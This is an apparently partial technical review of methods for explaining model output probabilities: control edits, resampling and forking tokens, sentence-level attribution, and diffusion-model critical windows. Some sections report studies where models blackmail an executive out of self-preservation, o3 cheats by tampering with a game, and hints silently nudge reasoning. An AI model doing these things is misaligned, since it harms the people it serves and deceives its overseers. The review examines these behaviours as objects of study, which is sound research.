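### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

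Even a clearly significant change in behaviour may have little to do with the part of the prompt the tester meant to study. Almost any edit shifts some token probabilities, so its effect would be significant with enough runs. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares the edit of interest with one that should make no difference.

Swapping the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions changed DeepSeek-R1's answers to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence of each question instead changed its answers to 14.1%, so the 14.9% figure is not by itself evidence of a strong sensitivity to gender.

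Yang and colleagues explain that nobody can change only the gender in a prompt. Replacing "male" with "female" also changes the tokens and how often they occur together in ordinary text, so the measured effect reflects all of these changes. Researchers can use a paraphrase to estimate how much of the effect would have occurred without the change in gender, provided the paraphrase alters about as many tokens as the gender edit.

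With this comparison, Yang and colleagues re-examined an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about as many as chance would produce. The method did detect a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies. Looking at the direction of each change helps there, because paraphrases shift answers in different directions and largely cancel out. Even a small effect of gender can then stand out if it always shifts answers the same way.

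The same approach would improve the test of the nurse sentence. Besides removing "I'm a nurse", a tester could replace it with "I'm on a train". If harmful replies are about equally common with both sentences, the profession doesn't explain the increase, even if removing "I'm a nurse" reliably lowers the rate.

The tester should also vary the wording of the rest of the request. A thousand runs of one wording measure the effect precisely for that wording but give little information about others. Helm and Priebe (2026), in *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, show that common statistical tests become invalid if they ignore this source of variation. They study simulated customers who compare two advertising messages, and propose a test that includes several wordings of the same instructions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*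 (2026) includes wording as a separate term in the variance split. It also allows for wordings that raise the rate on some items and lower it on others, which an average over items would hide.

Sometimes no edit makes much difference. Given a headline about layoffs at Tesla, Llama wrote right-leaning articles in all ten runs, and the search ran out of time before finding an explanation. Goethals and colleagues point out that their method is poorly suited to behaviour that a model shows whatever the prompt. If a more thorough search also finds nothing, the cause probably lies in the model itself.

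## When in the course of a text the outcome is settled

Editing a prompt changes the probability of a class before the model writes anything, and the probability also changes as the model writes. In the "Sure" or "No" example, the probability of a refusal is 0.34 at the start, 0.1 after "Sure" and 0.9 after "No". Once the text is complete, the probability is either 0 or 1.

Researchers track how the probability of an outcome changes over a text by resampling, which means restarting generation many times from a chosen point. Each restart produces a rollout, which is a continuation from that point to the end. The share of rollouts that end in a refusal, for example, estimates the probability of refusal at that point. Repeating this at every token or sentence gives a curve that shows where the outcome became more likely.

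Apart from numerical noise, rollouts from the same point have the same history and differ only in their later draws. This makes resampling a better controlled experiment than most studies of people can be.

### How one token moves a probability

Suppose a user asks who the British head of state is, and the model starts by stating the current year. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, use this question as an illustration. With invented numbers, the position just before the year might look like this:

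| Next token | Its probability | Probability of "King Charles" after it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| "2024" | 0.375 | 0.9 | 0.3375 |
| "2021" | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.0625 |

The contributions add up to 0.4, the probability of "King Charles" before the model writes the year. If it then draws "2024", the probability jumps from 0.4 to 0.9. A place where a single token shifts the outcome distribution this sharply is a forking point. (Image generators have similar moments, called critical windows.)

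The sum works at every position in every text:

P(class before the token) = sum over all tokens of P(token) × P(class after that token)

If one token raises the probability of a class, at least one other possible token must lower it. A nearly certain token can't change the class probability much. If a token has a probability of 0.99, the class probability before it is 0.99 times the probability after it, plus at most 0.01, so the two differ by at most one percentage point.

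The fork helps explain both the single answer and the class probability. A prompt that made "2024" more likely would also make "King Charles" more likely, as with "No" in the refusal example.

### The first studies of forking

Bigelow and colleagues looked for such points in answers from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. For each question, they generated one answer by always choosing the most likely token. At every position in that answer, they took up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5% and had the model generate 30 endings from each. A second model extracted the final answers, and they weighted each one by the probability of the token that led to it. Analysing one text took about a million tokens.

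In one example, the question concerned an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely one for the first 33 tokens. Then the model named the actress as Mia Sara, who was born in a different year, and almost all the probability moved to that wrong answer. In a word problem about electricity use, the most likely answer depended on whether the model opened a parenthesis after "weekly consumption". With the parenthesis it was $3,528, and with another token $504. (The correct answer was 21.)

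A statistical test for abrupt, lasting changes detected at least one in 63% of answers to a puzzle about joining the last letters of names, 43% of answers to a broad multiple-choice exam, 7% of short stories, and none of the answers to a coin-flip puzzle.

A flat curve doesn't prove that the outcome was unlikely to change, because it only reflects the tokens the model wrote. Bigelow and colleagues also estimated the chance of getting through a whole answer without drawing any token that would have drastically changed the outcome distribution. This chance averaged only 20% on the coin-flip puzzle and between 13% and 33% on the other tasks. Each such token was usually unlikely, but the model has many chances to draw one over a whole answer.

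The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) described the same idea in the same month. It calls these places pivotal tokens and finds them with less computation. Its method measures the chance of success at both ends of a stretch of text, and splits the stretch in two only if the chance differs. This can miss tokens whose effects cancel out within a stretch.

### From tokens to sentences

Reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, can produce thousands of tokens per question. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) therefore resampled from the start of each sentence rather than at every token. They picked ten maths problems that a model with 14 billion parameters solved in 25% to 75% of attempts, and analysed one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences, and the researchers ran 100 rollouts for each sentence.

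Comparing the answers before and after a sentence understates its effect, because some rollouts from before it will make the same point in other words. In the head-of-state example, "2024" raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.9, but the 0.4 already includes rollouts that drew "2024". Without them it is 0.1. Bogdan and colleagues therefore keep only rollouts in which the replacement sentence means something different. They measure the gap between the two distributions of answers by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

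sum over all answers of p × ln(p/q)

Here p is an answer's probability with a different sentence, and q is its probability with the original sentence. The result is zero if the two distributions are identical. In the example, it is 0.75 without the filter and 1.76 with it.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt had more effect on the final answer than calculations or recalled facts. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately, had suggested that calculations mattered more. Both results can be right, because a calculation may supply the answer but hardly change its probability if an earlier plan had already made that calculation almost certain.

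One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, not 20, because each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits but the first 6 is written as 110 rather than 0110. The model started towards 20, and its chance of reaching the right answer fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13 it began to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose steeply. Demanding an immediate answer at that point does not reveal the rise, because the model has not yet done the conversion.

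The method can miss important sentences when several routes lead to the same answer. Removing any one sentence then changes little, even if removing all of them together would have made the text fail. Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their study also used only ten problems.

### Reasons given for blackmail

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) used resampling in *Thought Branches* to study whether the reasons in a model's thinking affect what it does. They used a test in which the model plays Alex, an assistant with access to a company's email. Alex learns that an executive, Kyle, will wipe Alex at 5 pm and is having an affair. Models sometimes threaten to reveal the affair.

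Macar and colleagues collected reasoning texts that led to blackmail, 20 from each of four open reasoning models, and generated 100 rollouts per sentence. A judge sorted the responses into six classes, from acceptance to explicit blackmail. Another program labelled the sentences by type, such as assessing the situation, finding leverage, planning, or self-preservation ("My primary goal is survival").

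Deleting a sentence often doesn't get rid of its content, because the model writes it again later. Macar and colleagues define a sentence's resilience as the number of rounds of resampling it takes before the content stops reappearing. Self-preservation sentences had the lowest resilience of any type in all four models, at about one to four rounds.

They then measured importance again, using only rollouts in which nothing similar to the deleted sentence reappeared. Self-preservation sentences scored about 0.001 to 0.003, which would be a shift of two to four percentage points for a yes-or-no outcome with a probability near 50%. Planning sentences scored higher.

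The score for plans is hard to interpret because it depends on selecting rollouts by what they contain later, which is not a clean experiment. A rollout that never contains a plan to blackmail Kyle will seldom end in blackmail, so plans would score high almost by definition. The result for self-preservation is more convincing, because rollouts without self-preservation sentences still led to blackmail about as often, and inserting extra ones made almost no difference.

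The threat of being wiped may still drive the blackmail, since the emails about the wipe remain in the prompt whether or not the model comments on them. Macar and colleagues found that *stating* the motive has little effect. They describe this as a null finding from outside the network, which might process the threat without writing about it.

### Sentences from outside

Earlier researchers had tested reasoning by inserting sentences they had written themselves. Macar and colleagues compared such sentences with ones the model generated. At a given point, they had the model generate many possible next sentences and kept those with the desired meaning, such as doubt or an ethical concern. Handwritten sentences changed the blackmail rate very little on average, while the model's own sentences had larger effects and in some cases eliminated blackmail.

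The immediate effects were more alike. The plan changed within the next 128 characters after 65% of handwritten sentences and 67% of the model's own. Perhaps the model more often returned to its old plan after a handwritten one. On maths problems, only 9% of handwritten sentences had no immediate effect, compared with 32% of the model's own. So outside edits may be weak only on some tasks.

Reasoning models are also good at recovering from disruption. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) inserted false facts, faulty steps, random characters and unrelated text into the reasoning of nine models. The models still reached the right answer in most cases, although early disruptions did more harm than late ones. Phrases such as "wait" and "let me check" helped them recover. When an inserted sentence doesn't change the outcome,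 this may therefore be because the model corrected for foreign text, and a similar sentence could still have an effect when the model writes it.

### Small nudges from hints and names

In the cases so far, a few places in a text largely determined the outcome, but an influence can also be spread over many sentences that each have a small effect. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of that answer by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked a reasoning text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then added the first sentence, the first two, and so on, to a prompt without the hint, and generated 100 endings each time.

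The more sentences Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. They call this nudged reasoning. An earlier post about the work, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, suggests that a hint might raise the chance of a sentence favouring the hinted answer from 5% to 10%. No single sentence looks odd, but the effects add up. In informal tests, other models often failed to find the flaw in such texts, even when they could answer the question correctly themselves.

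Part of this pattern would appear without any hint, because Macar and colleagues chose texts that ended in the hinted answer, and any text that ends in a given answer must lead to it more and more reliably as it nears its end. A useful control would be texts that reached the same wrong answer without the hint. Comparing all the texts with and without the hint gives better evidence that the hint changes the reasoning. The word "Wait", which often introduces a correction, was 30% rarer with the hint.

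The last study by Macar and colleagues was about hiring. Qwen3 8B, a small open model, read résumés for a mid-level IT job and decided whether to interview the candidate. Versions of each résumé differed only in the name, which suggested a Black or White man or woman. For each of eight résumés and each name, the researchers generated 500 reasoning texts and resampled once from every sentence. One rollout per sentence gives almost no information about that sentence, but they grouped similar sentences from many texts and averaged their effects.

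Sentences such as "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" made an interview more likely for all eight résumés, by 1.2 to 7.5 percentage points. Noting that one candidate spoke English and Spanish made an interview 5.9 points less likely. Small effects need caution, because "The candidate is John Smith" lowered the interview rate by 2.6 points for one résumé and raised it by 1.5 for another, which looks like noise or an effect of the sentence's position.

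Sentences that raised the chance of an interview tended to appear more often for the candidates the model favoured overall, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.25). In a separate regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap between Black women and White men on average. This estimate didn't come from resampling and may be too high. "Therefore, the answer is no" precedes a rejection 99% of the time but has almost no effect of its own, because the earlier text has already settled the outcome. A regression can't distinguish sentences like this from those that influence the decision.

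This design comes closest to a class-level explanation. A fork in one text explains why that text turned out as it did. Explaining a rate also requires examining many texts to learn how often they reach such a fork and which way they go.

### Jumps that are only noise

Every point on these curves is estimated from a limited number of rollouts, so it has sampling error. Suppose the true probability of an answer stays at 50% throughout a text of 200 tokens, and a researcher generates 30 rollouts at each token. About ten pairs of neighbouring points will then differ by more than 25 percentage points by chance, and a reader could easily mistake these jumps for forks.

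*Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the variation is real. The study used 100 multiple-choice questions and two 8-billion-parameter models, resampling one model at every token and the other at every sentence. It ran 200 rollouts for each likely next token (1,000 on two of the questions), which produced 1.77 billion tokens of data.

If the jitter in the curves comes only from sampling, it should shrink in proportion to 1/√S, where S is the number of rollouts, giving a slope of −0.5 on a log-log plot. The measured slopes were between −0.48 and −0.49. With many rollouts, most of each curve became flat or drifted slowly, and a few sharp steps remained. Most tokens therefore hardly affect the answer, and the apparent sensitivity in small samples is largely sampling noise.

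That doesn't overturn the 2024 results. The earlier test looked for lasting changes rather than single jumps, and the collapse from Robin Tunney to Mia Sara is far too large and permanent to be noise. But a single spike on a curve based on 20 or 30 rollouts is weak evidence of a real change.

*Forking Fast* also reduces the number of rollouts needed by locating the sharp steps statistically and averaging neighbouring positions between them. When the researchers resampled every fourth token, this method made 30 rollouts about as accurate as 100. At the largest forks, it did slightly worse than the raw data. Its 90% intervals were also too narrow, containing the reference value only 48% to 64% of the time.

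A significance test can separate real jumps from noise, but it must account for the number of tokens tested. In *Cliff Tokens*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked for tokens at which a model's chance of solving a maths problem drops. They generated 64 rollouts at each token and counted a drop only if it exceeded 10 percentage points by a margin based on the sampling error. In one text, Llama 3.1 8B was factoring 1,092 into primes and wrote a second 7 instead of a 3. Most rollouts continuing from that error gave a wrong answer.

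New rollouts confirmed that many of these drops were real. On one set of problems, Llama reached the right answer 60% of the time when it restarted just before the first such token in a failed solution, and 23% of the time when it restarted just after. In another model's solution, the chance of a right answer fell from 69% to 34% at one token and from 44% to 16% at another, though neither token was the arithmetic mistake itself. The chance then recovered to 80% after the model wrote "But wait".

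Some of the drops can't be real, however. Depending on the model, Ko and colleagues classify 9% to 48% of them as "deterministic", meaning that the model gave the token a probability of at least about 99%. By the sum above, such a token can change the chance of success by at most one percentage point, provided the rollouts use the same settings as the original text. A measured drop of 18 points or more must then be a false alarm. The test produces false alarms for at most about 0.3% of tokens, but a long solution has thousands of tokens, so it can contain several. Ko and colleagues also found that training models to avoid deterministic cliffs helped less than training them to avoid the others, as one would expect if the deterministic ones were false alarms.

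Uncertainty about the next token doesn't identify a fork either. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives the example of a very long solution in which the chance of success moved between 62% and 100% early on and then stayed at 100%. Six of the ten places picked because the model was unsure of the next token were in the settled part, where only the wording was open.

### How early the outcome settles

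Whether a model will refuse seems to be settled very early. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, cut off the reasoning of four open models at different points and generated eight answers from each point. After the first 20% of the reasoning, the answers from a given point nearly always agreed on whether to refuse. On average, they varied about as much as they would with a refusal rate of 5% or 95%. The reasoning often appeared to swing between refusing and complying, but about 74% of these swings came when at least 95% of answers already had the same outcome.

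That average doesn't show how often the prompt had settled the outcome before any reasoning. If a model always refuses one request and never refuses another, the answers to each will agree wherever one cuts the text. Turning the reasoning on or off changed the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts, so many were probably of this kind. One would have to analyse the other prompts separately to learn when reasoning settles their outcomes.

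Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a model's preferred answer often becomes stable in a single step, well before the reasoning ends. Stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. But *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that on arithmetic the answer usually became stably correct only near the end. According to the same paper, researchers can sometimes read the eventual answer from a network's internal activity while the model would still give a different one.

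### What a turning point leaves unexplained

Resampling takes a lot of computation. Ko and colleagues needed 4,047 hours on high-end graphics chips for 1,610 solutions, so the method is more practical for studying a behaviour afterwards than for monitoring a model in use. Most of the evidence also comes from small models and questions with a short final answer. It may not apply to open-ended tasks, where someone first has to decide which outcomes count as the same.

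Researchers can apply the method to large commercial models by restarting an agent between actions instead of in the middle of a text. Gerson and Aditya did this with o3, an OpenAI model, in a game of noughts and crosses that it could not win fairly without help. It could spend points on a hint or cheat by tampering with the game. In one run, o3 tried to read its opponent's code early on and got only an error message. Restarting after this attempt led to cheating more often than restarting before it. Gerson and Aditya resampled only four runs, with 20 restarts at each point, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

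The failed attempt had given o3 no information about its opponent, but it may have shifted the odds by changing o3's later actions. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) points out that a step can have almost no direct effect on an agent's final decision and still change it by altering what the agent does next. Gerson and Aditya could find the action that shifted the odds but not why it did. They had no access to the network's internal activity and could see only a summary of o3's reasoning.

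## Image generators and their starting noise

A language model builds a text one token at a time and never goes back to change one. Many image generators instead use a process called diffusion. They start with a full-sized picture of random noise, like the static on an old television, and revise every pixel in a series of steps until a clear image remains. In some versions, all the randomness is in the starting noise, so researchers can study how one random draw leads to one image.

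### Removing noise step by step

To a computer, a picture is a list of numbers, usually three for each pixel. To train a diffusion model, engineers mix real pictures with noise:

noisy picture = √a × picture + √(1 − a) × noise

The noise is a list of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The number a sets how much of the picture remains once noise is added, from almost nothing when a is near 0 to nearly all of it when a is near 1. The network receives the noisy picture and the value of a, and learns to estimate the noise.

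To make a new image, the program starts with pure noise. At each step, the network estimates the noise in the current picture, and the program subtracts it to get an estimate of the clean picture. The early estimates are blurred, so the program mixes each one with slightly less noise than before and repeats the process, up to a thousand times.

The older, stochastic method mixes in some fresh random noise at every step. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, proposed a deterministic alternative, DDIM, that reuses only the network's own noise estimate. One formula covers both methods:

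next picture = √a′ × estimated clean picture + √(1 − a′ − s²) × estimated noise + s × fresh noise

Here a′ is the next value of a, and s sets the amount of fresh noise. Suppose a rises from 0.36 to 0.64 in one step, a pixel has the value 1.0, and the network estimates its noise at 0.5. The estimated clean value is (1.0 − 0.8 × 0.5)/0.6 = 1.0. With DDIM, s is 0, and the pixel's next value is always 0.8 × 1.0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 1.1. With the stochastic method, s is about 0.50, and the next value is 0.97 plus a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.50.

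The stochastic method and DDIM can use the same trained network, because training depends only on how a noisy picture relates to the clean one, not on the path between successive noisy pictures. From the same starting noise, the stochastic method produces very different images on different runs, while DDIM always produces the same image. Using 20 DDIM steps instead of 1,000 often gives nearly the same main features.

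### One distribution, two histories

If the steps become infinitely small, both methods turn into differential equations. Song, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2020), in *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations*, give them in this form, with time running backwards from noise to picture:

- stochastic: dx = (f − g² × score) dt + g dw
- deterministic: dx = (f − ½g² × score) dt

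The score is the direction in which a small change to the noisy picture would raise its probability fastest. The terms f and g describe how training shrinks pictures and adds noise, and dw is fresh noise. The stochastic equation pulls the picture towards likelier ones twice as strongly as the deterministic equation, called the probability-flow equation. It also adds random noise, which spreads the pictures out exactly as much as the extra pull gathers them, so the two equations give the same distribution of pictures at every noise level.

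As an extreme case, suppose pictures had only one pixel, and its brightness in the training data followed the same bell curve as the noise. The two terms of the deterministic equation would then cancel, so a pixel that started at 1.5 would stay at 1.5. Under the stochastic equation, the pixel's brightness would change randomly, and its final value would have almost nothing to do with its starting value. With either equation, about 16% of pictures would end up brighter than 1.

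The same explanation can account for the 16% share of bright pictures under both equations, because the share follows from the training data. But a particular picture comes out bright because of its starting noise under the first equation, and mostly because of the later random draws under the second. No number of finished pictures would show which equation had produced them. The output distribution therefore doesn't determine how a single output came about, and an explanation of a class's probability can be correct without explaining that.

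This equivalence holds only in the ideal case. Cont (2026), in *Mimicking diffusion processes with differential equations*, proves it under certain conditions on the score, and gives a counterexample in which the distributions are well defined but no well-behaved deterministic flow from time zero reproduces them. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that errors in the network and in the step size affect the two samplers differently. These errors can be large. The DDIM paper scored generated images by how far their statistics were from those of real ones, so lower scores are better. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, DDIM scored 13.4 with ten steps and the stochastic method scored 41.1. With 1,000 steps, they scored 4.0 and 4.7 respectively. Changing the sampler may therefore make a class of images more or less common, so a report of the class's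 frequency should include which sampler was used.

### Separate models, nearly the same image

In *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that different diffusion models trained on the same data often produce similar images from the same starting noise, so the link between noise and image is mostly not an accident of training. They took seven models trained on CIFAR-10, which differed in design and training method, and gave them the same 10,000 starting noises, using deterministic samplers. They then counted how often two models' images passed a similarity threshold. Even the least similar pair of models passed it for 70% of the noises.

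Song and colleagues had predicted this when they introduced the probability-flow equation. The score is the only part of that equation that depends on the network, and the correct score depends only on the data and on how training adds noise. Two networks that learned it perfectly would therefore turn the same noise into the same image.

However, agreement depends on the amount of training data. When trained on few pictures, Zhang and colleagues' models memorised them, and agreed because the same starting noise led each model to the same memorised picture. With more pictures, agreement fell, then rose again as the models produced matching new images. When the models had to fill in the missing part of a picture, only networks of similar design agreed. Two older kinds of image generator, GANs and VAEs, showed little agreement.

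Models trained on different pictures can also produce similar images from the same noise. Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, divided 60,000 photographs of faces into two halves and trained separate models on them. Given the same noise, the models produced faces that were closer to each other than to the nearest training photograph.

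Wang and colleagues traced much of this to the average picture and the covariance, which records how strongly each pair of pixel values varies together. They built a predictor using only these two simple statistics. It stretches or shrinks the starting noise along each main pattern of variation until its spread matches that of the training data. For example, if photographs differ a lot in overall brightness, noise that happens to be slightly bright overall becomes a distinctly bright picture. The faces it produced looked much like those from the networks.

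They then tested the explanation by changing its supposed cause. When they divided the photographs so that the two halves had different averages or spreads, the models agreed much less. This is better evidence than the resemblance alone. It also means that an explanation of one image can leave out many details, because other photographs with similar statistics would have led to much the same image.

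Neighbouring starting noises lead to similar images, as Zhang and colleagues found, whereas neighbouring seeds lead to unrelated draws. Images of dogs therefore come from whole regions of possible noise, and their frequency is the probability that the starting noise falls in one of those regions.

### Predicting an image from its noise

These results show that the data largely determine which image a noise becomes, but they don't say how a model makes images that aren't in its training data. That is puzzling, because a network that did its training task perfectly could never do so. The best possible estimate of the clean picture is a weighted average of all the training pictures, in which picture i has a weight proportional to

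exp(−dᵢ² / (2(1 − a)))

where dᵢ is the distance between the current noisy picture and the i-th training picture, shrunk by √a. This is the softmax formula from text generation again, with −dᵢ²/2 as the score and 1 − a as the temperature. As the noise decreases, so does the temperature, until the closest training picture has all the weight. The result is an exact copy of it.

In *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, Kamb and Ganguli (2024) attribute new images to two limits on what convolutional networks can compute. These networks apply the same small filters all over a picture, so their output at one pixel depends only on a patch around it (locality), and the same patch gives the same output wherever it is (equivariance). Kamb and Ganguli derived the best estimate possible under both limits. It is still a weighted average, but each pixel now has its own weights,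 which depend on how well the patch around it matches every patch in the training data.

The resulting images are mosaics of training patches. Suppose the training data consist of one black picture and one white picture, and the patches are 3 pixels wide. An unrestricted network would produce only those two pictures. Under the two limits, the network could produce any black-and-white picture in which each pixel has the majority colour of the 3 × 3 patch around it. The number of such pictures grows exponentially with their size.

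Kamb and Ganguli fitted one quantity to the trained networks, the patch size at each noise level, and adjusted the theory for the edges of pictures. They then gave the same starting noise to the theory and to two kinds of convolutional network, and compared the images pixel by pixel. An r² of 1 would mean a perfect match. The median values were:

| Training data | ResNet | UNet |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
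| FashionMNIST (clothes) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

(For the UNet's faces, a version of the theory without equivariance fitted best. The paper's abstract gives slightly higher figures, 0.94 to 0.96, for the best network on each dataset.)

The theory also explains a class of errors. Networks trained on pictures of clothes sometimes produce trousers with three legs, and the theory predicts these errors when given the same starting noise. In the last part of the process, the patches are less than about 5 pixels wide, so whether a leg forms in one place doesn't depend on how many are forming elsewhere, and the total is often wrong. Kamb and Ganguli don't report how well the theory predicts the frequency of these errors.

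These results come from small networks and simple, low-resolution pictures. More capable image generators also use attention, which lets every part of a picture affect every other part and so violates the theory's assumption of locality. For 100 images from a model with attention, the theory's predictions had a median r² of 0.77. A formula that can only copy training pictures reached 0.48 on the same images, so matching the rough pattern of light and dark accounts for a good part of the score. The model with attention often produced a recognisable object where the theory predicted only a mosaic.

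Later work disputes where the locality comes from. According to *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey, Lukoianov and colleagues (2025) found that it can come from the data instead of the network's design. In natural photographs, nearby pixels are closely related, so an estimate based only on the covariance between pixels is also local. In photographs of aligned faces, distant pixels are related too, and trained networks use them. Imperceptible changes to the training pictures also changed which pixels the networks used. The covariance estimate predicted images better than earlier analytic models, and combining it with Kamb and Ganguli's formula gave the most accurate model so far.

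Predicting individual images well isn't enough to establish why they look as they do. In this dispute, two theories matched the same images but gave different causes, and researchers needed an experiment on the training data to tell them apart.

Other successors extend the theory or try to simplify it. *A Boltzmann Kernel for Discrete Diffusion* (2026) derives a similar formula for diffusion models that work with tokens. *Information Spreading in Diffusion Models from Effective Field Theory* (2026) looks for a theory that replaces the training data with a few numbers. That would improve understanding, because Kamb and Ganguli's formula requires comparing each patch with every patch in the training set.

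### Critical windows

Some features of an image, such as whether it shows a cat or a dog, take shape during a short part of the process that researchers call a critical window. These windows resemble the forking points in a text, but resampling doesn't find them with a deterministic sampler, because restarting from a half-finished picture always gives the same image. In *Critical windows*, Li and Chen (2024) therefore study whether a finished image keeps the feature after a certain amount of noise is added and then removed.

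A mixture of two bell curves shows what happens. Suppose each picture is a single number. Half are dogs, spread around +10 with a standard deviation of 1, and half are cats, spread around −10. Adding noise for a time t multiplies each number by e⁻ᵗ and adds enough noise to keep the standard deviation of each group at 1. The centres are then at +c and −c, where c = 10e⁻ᵗ, and a noisy picture at position x came from a dog with probability

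1 / (1 + exp(−2cx))

Averaging this over all noisy dogs gives the chance that a dog is still a dog after the noise has been added and removed:

| Time t | Centres | Chance of still being a dog |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±3.7 | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | ±2.2 | 98% |
| 2 | ±1.4 | 87% |
| 3 | ±0.5 | 60% |
| 4 | ±0.2 | 52% |

Generation starts at the bottom of this table, where there is the most noise, and moves up. Until about t = 4, the picture is almost equally likely to become either animal. By t = 1, the species is practically certain and only details are undecided. If the centres were at ±100, the same changes would occur at values of t about 2.3 higher, but over no wider a range.

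With a deterministic sampler, every positive starting number in this example becomes a dog, so the starting noise fixes the species well before the window. This is consistent with the table, because a little fresh noise can easily move a picture across the boundary at zero before the window but hardly ever can afterwards. As with seeds, whether the outcome is still undecided depends on what one holds fixed.

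Li and Chen prove a general result for mixtures of groups that each have a single peak and tails at least as thin as a bell curve's. Take brown cats, which are part of the larger group of all cats. Two times matter:

- *T_lower*: how long one must add noise before brown cats and cats in general become almost indistinguishable.
- *T_upper*: how long one can add noise before cats begin to overlap noticeably with everything else.

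If someone adds noise to pictures of brown cats for any time between T_lower and T_upper and then removes it, the results will be cats of all colours, distributed almost like cats in general. T_lower depends mainly on the logarithm of the largest distance between brown cats and other cats, and T_upper on the logarithm of the smallest distance between cats and non-cats. Such an interval therefore exists if cats are sufficiently more similar to one another than to anything else. For nested groups, the theorem gives a sequence of these intervals, in which broad features emerge before finer ones. The theorem assumes a perfect score and infinitely small steps, so it is only a guide to how real generators behave.

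### The same theory for text

*Blink of an eye* (Li, Karan and Chen, 2025) extended the theory to groups of any shape and to any generator that reverses a gradual loss of information. Images lose information when noise is added, and text loses it when tokens are deleted from the end, so for text the experiment becomes the resampling that researchers already use on language models.

The theorem measures the difference between two distributions by their total variation distance, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any class of outputs. Suppose that, after some amount of loss, brown cats and all cats are within ε of each other, while cats and non-cats are at least 1 − ε² apart. Restoring the lost information then gives a distribution that differs from that of all cats by at most

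ε × (1 + max(1, W)/√2)

where W is the probability of non-cats divided by that of cats. The proof has two steps. Brown cats and other cats are nearly the same after the loss, and the same restoring process can't make them more different. And since damaged cats hardly overlap with damaged non-cats, the process rarely turns one into the other.

If half of all pictures show cats, W is 1, and with an ε of 0.05 no class's probability can be off by more than about 9 percentage points. If only 1% show cats, W is 99 and the bound is above 1, so it rules nothing out. The theorem is therefore useful for rare classes only if ε is far smaller. It also takes the probability of each group as given, so it can't explain why 1% of pictures show cats, though it can locate the point where a generator settles on them.

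In a test on text, Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B complete five sentences by choosing between two words, such as "Pirate" and "Ninja". They cut the answers off at different points and resampled the rest, for 10,000 generations in all. The chance of getting the same answers again jumped exactly where the first letters of each choice appeared. This confirms the theory, though the result was easy to guess in this case.

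They also tested three models on seven sets of reasoning and maths questions, using 400 questions from each set. They cut each answer at a series of points, resampled the rest 100 times from each point, and counted a critical window wherever the probability of reaching the same final answer rose by more than 50 percentage points between neighbouring points. With 100 samples, a jump that large would almost never occur by chance. On one set of maths problems, critical windows appeared in 42% of Llama's answers, 30% of Phi-3's and 17% of Qwen 2.5's.

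Wrong answers contained windows more often than right ones, by 11 to 33 percentage points for Llama. Question difficulty could explain this gap. On an easy question, nearly every attempt reaches the right answer from the start, which leaves no room for a large jump. Hard questions could therefore produce both more windows and more errors, so the gap doesn't show that sudden turns cause mistakes. Separating the two explanations would require comparing right and wrong answers to the same question.

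## Internal features that make a behaviour more or less frequent

Editing a prompt or restarting a text halfway shows when a class of behaviour becomes more or less probable, but not what inside the network causes the change. Mechanistic interpretability studies those internal causes. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe its aim as explaining "why the output distribution is as it is". They separate the model, the network that gives each possible next token a probability, from the system around it, which samples tokens and may run tools, and a model-level explanation covers only the network.

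A class probability also depends on how the program samples from the network's scores. In the "Sure" or "No" example, lowering the temperature for the first token from 1 to 0.5 reduces the probability of "No" from 0.3 to 0.16 and the refusal rate from 34% to 22%, although the network computes the same scores. An account of the network therefore explains a refusal rate only in combination with the sampling settings. Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect model-level explanations to be insufficient for systems with elaborate sampling methods or several interacting agents.

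### Finding a feature and testing it

As a network processes a token, each layer passes on a long list of numbers, called activations. Individual numbers in the list seldom have a clear meaning, so researchers look for directions that represent features. A direction is a fixed list d of the same length, and its feature is strong when the activations have a large component along d.

The usual tool for finding features is a sparse autoencoder, a second and much simpler network. It learns to rebuild every list of activations from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions:

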